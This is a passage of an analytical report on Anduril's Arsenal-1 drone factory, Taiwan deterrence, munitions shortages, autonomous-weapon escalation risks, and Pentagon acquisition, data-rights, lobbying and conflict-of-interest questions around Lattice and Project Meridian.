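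Drones for that purpose would have to be in place beforehand. Cancian and colleagues warn that China could cut Taiwan off for weeks or months, so the United States could not keep supplying it as it has supplied Ukraine. In 2026, Taiwan was waiting for about $32 billion of American arms, including Altius drones. A huge factory in Ohio would help little in the first month unless its products had already crossed the Pacific. The factory would matter more in a long war, which Pettyjohn and colleagues think is likely if neither side wins quickly.

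### Arsenal-1 in late 2026

Brose told Congress that Arsenal-1 would have up to 5 million square feet, employ more than 1,500 workers and produce tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year. The first Fury came off the line in July 2026, only 18 months after Anduril announced the plant, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). By October the site had just over 300 employees, as J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026) reports.

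The Fury line can make 50 aircraft a year with one shift and 150 with three. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of ‘Fury’ Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*, Anduril stressed that capacity is not the same as orders and would not disclose how many aircraft it planned to build. The Air Force ordered both Fury and a rival from General Atomics into production in June, so Anduril will share the program.

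Anduril is unlikely to build tens of thousands of Furies. The Air Force has talked of paying $25 million to $30 million for each aircraft of this type, so 10,000 of them would cost at least $250 billion. Anduril can reach its target only with smaller products, such as the Barracuda and the Roadrunner interceptor drone, and it planned to have production lines for both by the end of 2026.

Anduril has built the first part of the plant quickly. The first building has 775,000 square feet of production space, according to Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril’s Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead*, or about 15 percent of the final target. The company does not plan to reach the full 5 million square feet until 2035, but Brose argued that the weapons had to arrive in large numbers this decade.

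### Parts and explosives

Suppliers could also hold Anduril back. Cancian and colleagues list shortages of solid rocket motors, castings, ball bearings, missile seekers and microelectronics, and a dependence on China for advanced battery components. Brose's production target excludes "energetics", meaning explosives and propellants, which need separate facilities. In the game for the House committee, the team playing China banned exports of energetic materials used in American weapons.

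Using commercial parts avoids some of these shortages but worsens others. Bathtub makers can help make airframes, and Anduril's rocket-motor plant addresses another gap. But many commercial electronics and batteries come from China. When Beijing sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in 2024, the company had to ration its customers' batteries. To support its claim that commercial supply chains are robust, Anduril would need to count how many parts would still arrive during a war with China, which the 94 percent figure for Fury doesn't measure.

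### Escalation and autonomy

Some researchers think autonomous weapons could start a war that nobody chose. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in the journal *Survival* in 2017 that opposing systems, reacting to each other in fractions of a second, could escalate a conflict over a misread signal before any leader had time to step in. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military AI, calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms can cause in stock markets.

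Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much open to interpretation. China would try to jam the links between drones and their operators, so drones that can choose targets without a link are more useful. A commander might decide when and where to release a thousand drones but have no control over individual shots.

An arms race is another risk, and Brose's own evidence about Chinese manufacturing makes it look worse. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it is well placed to win a contest to build cheap weapons in large numbers. Anduril can reply that Taiwan's defenders need only sink a limited number of troop ships crossing open water, not match China's output, and that each missile would cost far less than its target. That reply is persuasive for the strait, but less so for American bases in Japan and Guam,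 which China could attack with cheap drones of its own.

If autonomous weapons worked as Anduril hopes, they could raise the risk of nuclear war. In Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese teams' invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. Any other effective defense of Taiwan, including one built on LRASMs, could create the same risk.

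Cheap weapons might also make a crisis safer. In the original CSIS games, 90 percent of aircraft losses happened on the ground, and parked aircraft and forward-deployed carriers give China a reason to strike first. As the strategist Thomas Schelling put it, "A fine deterrent can make a superb target." Thousands of missiles scattered in trucks and containers would be a much less tempting target.

### Political resolve

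China's leaders also have to believe that the United States would fight. In the CSIS games, American forces suffered about half as many casualties in three weeks as in 20 years in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cancian and colleagues warn that China might risk an invasion if it thought Americans would refuse to bear such losses. Deterrence also depends on whether Taiwan would resist and whether Japan would let American aircraft use its bases.

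Anduril's best answer is that machines reduce the number of Americans at risk, which makes a promise to intervene more believable. This is partly right, but the crews of ships and air bases would still be at risk. Beijing could also find the promise less believable, because a government willing to send only machines may not care enough to risk lives.

China might choose a blockade instead of an invasion. For *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a blockade and found that it would be neither easy nor low-risk for Beijing, since the fighting could easily spread. Anti-ship missiles would be useful if the fighting spread, but until then Taiwan would mostly need fuel, stockpiles and escorted cargo ships.

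### Ukraine and the Persian Gulf

In November 2022, William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, said that "tech bros" weren't helping much in Ukraine and that the war depended on producing serious weapons in quantity. He advised his audience to ask anyone with an exciting prototype when it would go into production, how many would be made, what each would cost, and how it would work against China.

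LaPlante was right about most American startups, as Altius later showed, but cheap drones became far more important than his remark suggested. Russia and Ukraine have each used up to hundreds of thousands of them a month, according to CSIS. Ukraine's experience supports Anduril's case for mass production more than it supports the company's products.

In 39 days of strikes on Iran before a ceasefire in April 2026, American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk and about 1,100 JASSM-ER cruise missiles. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that they used about half the prewar stock of three important munitions, including the Patriot interceptor, and about a third of several others. CSIS expects rebuilding to take one to four years, helped by missiles already on order. *The American Military's Center of Gravity*, from POGO, a group that monitors Pentagon spending,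 gives a lead time of four to seven years for replacing what was fired.

The United States did not run out of long-range missiles. Once it had destroyed much of Iran's air defense, its aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. China's defenses are much stronger, so American pilots might have to rely on long-range missiles for weeks. The war confirms Brose's warning about slow replacement, though the United States used hardly any of the LRASMs that would matter most against China.

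Cheap drones had a mixed record. American forces had an affordable drone, the LUCAS, with a range of about 500 miles, but too few of them to match Iran's salvos. Iran fired more than 2,000 drones in the first four days, and American forces were so short of cheap interceptors that they sometimes shot down the drones with $1 million air-to-air missiles. After a week, Iranian drone launches had fallen by 83 percent.

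Iran's arsenal of cheap drones was one of the best known in the world, but it also failed to deter the United States from going to war with Iran. China would face a much stronger opponent than the United States did, so the cases aren't equivalent, but a large stock of cheap weapons isn't enough by itself to deter an attack.

### The established contractors' output

Lockheed plans to raise production of its newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, and to expand capacity for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, from 96 to 400. RTX has announced targets of more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 500 Standard Missile 6s a year. These plans challenge Brose's claim that exquisite weapons can't be produced at scale. But Lockheed's two increases would be three- to fourfold, well short of tenfold.

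Most of this is still a promise. The Pentagon had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023, with deliveries due to resume by April 2027. CSIS estimates that a full batch of missiles ordered under the 2027 budget would take more than four years to arrive. It blames the low stocks largely on small orders and factories sized for peacetime, and notes that the services have often cut munitions to pay for ships and aircraft. If small orders are the main cause, Anduril could face the same problem, because a service that won't buy enough LRASMs may not buy enough Barracudas either. However, *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed an agreement in July 2026 to expand Barracuda-500 production.

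### Why deterrence is hard to observe

Outsiders can rarely tell why deterrence succeeded, although they can see when it fails. If China has not invaded Taiwan by 2035, Anduril will be able to credit its weapons, while others will credit nuclear weapons, Taiwan's army or the damage a war would do to China's trade. Beijing may also never have intended to invade.

Analysts could still test part of the argument by rerunning the CSIS game with an extra $1 billion of missiles, either about 330 LRASMs at $3 million each or about 4,600 Barracudas, and counting the Chinese transports that each option sinks. The result would depend on how many missiles survive jamming and air defenses. The Pentagon would first need realistic trials to estimate that, and it would probably keep the results secret. If China's navy started fitting invasion ships with expensive defenses against drones, that would be a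 sign that it takes the threat seriously, although those defenses would also make the drones less effective.

Better evidence usually becomes available too late to be useful. Jones quotes the Soviet defense minister Dmitry Ustinov telling his Warsaw Pact allies that the military balance was "at the moment not in our favor". Historians could read such records only after the alliance had collapsed, and they are unlikely to see similar Chinese records for decades.

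## Who gains influence over what the Pentagon buys?

The Pentagon chooses weapons largely on judgment because nobody can measure deterrence in advance, and companies compete to influence that judgment. Anduril does so openly and treats new buying rules as part of its mission. Schimpf told Congress in 2023 that the country must "reboot" the system behind the arsenal of democracy. Anduril argues that the old rules suit the primes, so changing them would give the Pentagon more companies to choose from.

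Anduril can also argue that the primes have far more political influence. Lockheed Martin alone usually reports spending more than $10 million a year on federal lobbying. In a 2025 study for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, Stephen Semler and the longtime arms industry critic William Hartung calculated that the Big Five had received $771 billion in Pentagon contracts over five years. If newcomers didn't lobby, Congress would hear mostly from companies that profit from the present system.

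This is a good argument for letting Anduril into the market. Whether the public benefits in the long run depends on whether the market stays open once Anduril is established.

### Who controls the software

In its 2022 manifesto, Anduril asked the Pentagon to change its approach to data rights, meaning the government's rights to use, alter and share the designs and code it buys. The company's general counsel, Babak Siavoshy, argues in Acquisition Talk's *New approaches to intellectual property with Babak Siavoshy* (2022) that software makes even Anduril's drones and submarines special. He set out the legal case in Future, a magazine published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an Anduril investor.

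The Pentagon wants data rights because it fears lock-in. If only one company can repair or modify a weapon, that company can raise its prices. For example, the Pentagon did not obtain much of the technical data for the F-35 and still depends on Lockheed to maintain the jet.

Under current rules, the government's rights depend mostly on who paid for development. If a company paid for its own military software, the usual license lets the government run each copy on one computer at a time. If the government shared the cost, it normally gets "government purpose rights", which let any agency use the code and let officials give it to a rival contractor. After five years, the government can share the code with anyone.

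Siavoshy thinks both vendors and officials abuse this arrangement. A vendor can pay for one small but essential component and keep the rights to it, which leaves taxpayers with "Swiss cheese data rights" to a system they mostly funded. Officials can give low scores to bidders who won't hand over their code, which drives good software companies away. In his hypothetical example, a company builds a prototype for $3 million and gives up the rights. An official then passes the code to a traditional contractor, which spends six years and $500 million on it before the program is canceled. He names no real program, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

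Anduril wants vendors to keep more rights on small programs and in the prototype phase, and the government to gain more as it spends more. It would also confine the government's rights to a particular program, allow subscriptions, and make officials weigh the drawbacks of demanding code as well as the benefits. To prevent lock-in, it relies on open interfaces, which are published rules for how one system exchanges data with another.

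Open interfaces help less than this suggests. Suppose an air base connects 10 radars and 20 interceptors through Lattice. With an open interface, a rival can easily sell the base an eleventh radar. But to replace Lattice itself, the rival would have to connect all 30 devices to its own software, and the base would have to retrain its operators. Connecting the devices would be much easier if they all already followed a government-controlled standard, but Anduril's proposal would also accept standards set by industry.

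Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Awards $20B Anduril to Deploy Lattice AI Open Architecture* describes Lattice as both proprietary and open-architecture. Anduril's license reflects this combination, since outside developers own the applications they write but can use the company's development kit only for permitted purposes.

Siavoshy is right that owning the code doesn't guarantee independence, since the Pentagon fully owns many systems that nobody can connect to anything else. A better safeguard would be a government-controlled interface, plus an option to buy the source code at a price agreed before the first large order. Without that safeguard, Anduril has a strong legal claim to keep whatever it paid to develop.

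### The 2025 reforms

Several of the Pentagon's 2025 reforms resemble Acquisition Talk's list of the manifesto's proposals.

| Anduril's 2022 proposal | Current Pentagon practice | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Buy software more as commercial customers do | Officials prefer Other Transaction agreements for software | Close |
| Loosen contracting timelines | Hegseth abolished the joint requirements review and favors faster agreements | Close |
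| Let vendors keep more data rights | The two sides can negotiate data rights in each Other Transaction agreement | Partial |
| Judge products by performance | Officials can choose on merit, but often from papers, slides and videos | Partial |
| Recompete large programs frequently | A successful prototype can enter production without another contest | Little |

The reforms have done more to help companies win orders quickly than to make them compete with rivals to keep those orders. Hegseth acknowledged the tradeoff in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

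The resemblance doesn't prove that Anduril caused the changes. Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also lobbied or testified for wider use of Other Transaction agreements. Congress let these agreements extend from prototypes to production in its defense bill for fiscal 2016, before Anduril existed. Brose was then staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which helped write the bill. He later joined Anduril, which benefits from the provision.

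### How Other Transaction agreements work

NASA began using Other Transaction agreements in the 1950s. The Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, turned them into a quick way to buy commercial technology. Officials describe a problem, and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides or video demonstrations. Officials then choose one or more companies and negotiate terms, including price and data rights.

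The law counts the original pitches as a competition, so a successful prototype can go into production without a second one. A startup can avoid the "valley of death" between prototype and production, but a rival with a better product a year later may never get a chance to bid. The agreements are also exempt from the Competition in Contracting Act, and it is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an award in court.

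The number of agreements grew from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Production that followed from prototypes nearly doubled between fiscal 2021 and 2024, but only to $2.2 billion, or about 12 percent of the 2024 total. Most of the money still goes to research and prototypes, so this route has not yet brought many companies large production orders.

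Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon buying under President Obama, encouraged officials to use these agreements in some cases. But he considers them a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals, and he warns of corruption and of contracts too badly written for officials to enforce.

Auditors have struggled to check whether he is right. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department didn't know how many agreements it had, what they were worth or which prototypes had reached production. The Government Accountability Office still found gaps in the data in September 2025. The Pentagon sends Congress a list every year but doesn't publish it, and the main public database of federal contracts doesn't cover the agreements. The Pentagon could fix most of these problems without delaying awards, but for now the growth figures are approximate and outsiders can't tell how often the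 agreements produce better weapons.

### Investors, lobbyists and former colleagues

Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, thinks venture capital has changed what the Pentagon values. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and need a few to grow very large, so they favor speed, scale and risk. Schwarz sees the same values in the new defense culture and thinks it serves "the vectors that make Silicon Valley VC investors enormously rich." She also thinks "move fast and break things" is a poor motto for a conscientious military.

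Her criticism fits Anduril, whose valuation depends on far larger orders, whether or not the military's needs grow as fast. The primes' shareholders want larger orders too, but Anduril is under more pressure to expand quickly, which could lead a company to sell a weapon before it is ready.

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, compares the boom to the California Gold Rush, except that much of the money comes from taxpayers. He expects many of the startups to fail while the total keeps growing, as long as the public accepts larger Pentagon budgets. Anduril's model answers part of his objection, because investors should bear the losses from products that nobody buys. His concern about the budget remains, since investors who have already paid for factories have a strong reason to lobby for more spending.

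The historian Susannah Glickman focuses more on the politics of the new firms. In her account, they promise a software-driven industrial revolution and want to achieve it by taking guaranteed contracts away from the primes. On this view, they object less to the guarantees than to who receives them. Anduril's deal for the Baltimore shipyard, with its guaranteed customer, fits that description.

Hartung and the historian Michael Brenes made a related argument for the Quincy Institute in 2024, warning that private investors could push the Pentagon into adopting unproven AI weapons before anyone had properly considered the risks. Hartung has criticized the primes for decades, so he is not defending the old system. He would probably think that taxpayers lose if Lockheed and Anduril compete for a larger budget, whichever company wins.

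The new firms' lobbying is growing quickly, though the Big Five still spend far more. Nine AI contractors increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, according to a July 2026 analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024.

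The article's text does not list the nine companies, so these figures may not include Anduril. The Bulletin chose firms that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office, or that owned a large share of a company that did. Anduril might qualify, since that office awarded it an agreement worth about $100 million in December 2024, but most of its business is in weapons and sensors.

Personal connections may matter more than lobbying budgets. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, used to work at Anduril. Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in the company, sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. The prime contractors have hired retired generals and sent executives into government for decades. Officials with no industry experience might also be easier for any contractor to mislead. But someone who has worked for Anduril should stay out of decisions about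 its contracts, and the public can only check whether they do if the Pentagon publishes recusals.

Toh and Ayoub (2026) found in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, that Palantir and Anduril had increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Industry leaders were also taking a larger part in making acquisition policy. The two companies sell partly competing software, but they formed a partnership in December 2024 (Defense One, 2024). Partners can still compete for later contracts, but their cooperation reduces the pressure that two new suppliers would otherwise put on prices.

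### The Army's $20 billion agreement

In March 2026 the Army signed an enterprise contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over 10 years. It replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements and covers Lattice, hardware, computing and support. Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026) compares it with the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, which merged 75 contracts and is worth up to $10 billion.

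The $20 billion is a limit on what the government can spend. The government commits money only when it places an order, as GovCon Wire explains. "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle," Anduril executive Matthew Steckman told reporters, according to DroneXL (2026). Mathews (2026) reported that the first order was for $87 million, which is less than half of 1 percent of the limit.

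There are good reasons for such a contract. According to the U.S. Army (2026), agreed prices save weeks of negotiation, larger orders bring discounts, and the Army no longer pays other contractors a markup for passing on Anduril's products. A shared system also helps defend against small drones, because a base that can't exchange data with its neighbors may miss an attack or shoot at a friendly aircraft.

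Rivals can still compete, and the Army says the contract "will not substitute for competition on any future programs." But that promise still allows the Army to expand Anduril's existing work. For example, an Army office that needs software to track drones can order Lattice at an agreed price, or spend months running a contest that Anduril might win anyway. An office in a hurry will usually order Lattice, even if a competitor's product is slightly better or cheaper.

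Each order also makes Anduril harder to replace. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone task force described Lattice as the command-and-control backbone for several agencies. The Army values Lattice's connections to hundreds of military systems, and a new competitor would have to reproduce many of those connections.

Anduril's 2022 advice to recompete large programs often would be a good rule for this contract. The first five-year period ends in 2031, when the Army must decide whether to extend the contract for another five years. It could invite rivals to a trial in 2030, give every entrant the same radars, drones and interceptors, and base its decision on the result.

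### Project Meridian

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth appointed Palmer Luckey, Elon Musk and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich to direct Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. They will identify weapons and technologies the military needs and propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Their findings are due by January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*.

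Luckey knows a great deal about autonomous weapons, and a study of them would be poor without advice from people who build them. But he could also help recommend the kind of weapons his company sells. McQue and Bowman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that both Anduril and Musk's SpaceX could benefit.

In the same speech, Hegseth announced a likely customer, a new Autonomous Warfare Command that is due by October 2027 and will have its own budget and authority to buy weapons. He wants it to supply "mass drones" alongside existing high-end weapons, much like the high-low mix Brose recommends. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) quotes Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, who thinks the command is meant to avoid oversight that autonomous weapons badly need. Turse also notes that the memo creating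 Meridian is only four paragraphs long.

In November, the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued over the Pentagon's "Future of Warfare" committee (CREW, *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth's illegal "Future of Warfare" committee*). They allege that the Pentagon broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that generally requires outside advisory panels to have balanced membership, open meetings and public records. Forster (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing*, describes an accusation in a lawsuit that the project is a way for billionaires to make money.

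The Pentagon's description of the project addresses some of this. Hegseth said Meridian is "not about developing new strategies or new policies" and will identify "capabilities we must master". Academic and policy experts will support the directors, and the public will be able to read the main report. But a weapons company's interests matter most in a list of needed capabilities, and the classified annex could contain the most valuable recommendations.

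The Pentagon's plan to commission the study through a partner organization, not named in the memo, may also help it in court. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the advisory committee law did not cover a panel that a private contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration. The watchdogs can reply that Hegseth himself announced who would direct this study.

Luckey's legal status matters too, because federal conflict-of-interest law may not apply to someone working for an outside organization. The law generally bars government employees, including temporary ones, from official work that affects their own finances, unless they get a waiver. Whatever the court decides, the Pentagon could publish the directors' financial interests with the report and have Luckey recuse himself from recommendations about products Anduril sells.

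The White House and Anduril announced the Baltimore shipyard weeks after his appointment. That timing is weak evidence of favoritism, because negotiations over a contract of that size had almost certainly begun earlier. Purchases that follow Meridian's recommendations will be more revealing, especially if the recommendations describe features that only Anduril offers.

### Signs of an open market

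The Pentagon could begin by publishing its large Other Transaction agreements, with secret technical details removed. Outsiders could then see who competed, what rights the government received and how much it eventually paid. A company-by-company breakdown of the $2.2 billion in follow-on production would show whether the new rules have helped many suppliers or only a few.

Reopening existing contracts to competition would provide stronger evidence, provided that the established supplier can lose. If the Army held a new contest for its drone-defense software and Anduril won on performance and price, critics would have less reason to attribute its position to influence. If Anduril lost and the Army switched suppliers within a reasonable time, that would also show that open interfaces can prevent lock-in.

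Production orders for other new firms matter most. Mathews writes that the Pentagon is placing big bets on "a select few" startups. Its May 2026 agreements for low-cost cruise missiles are more encouraging because they include three companies besides Anduril, but one of the four could still get nearly all the orders. The Pentagon should report how many missiles it buys from each company.
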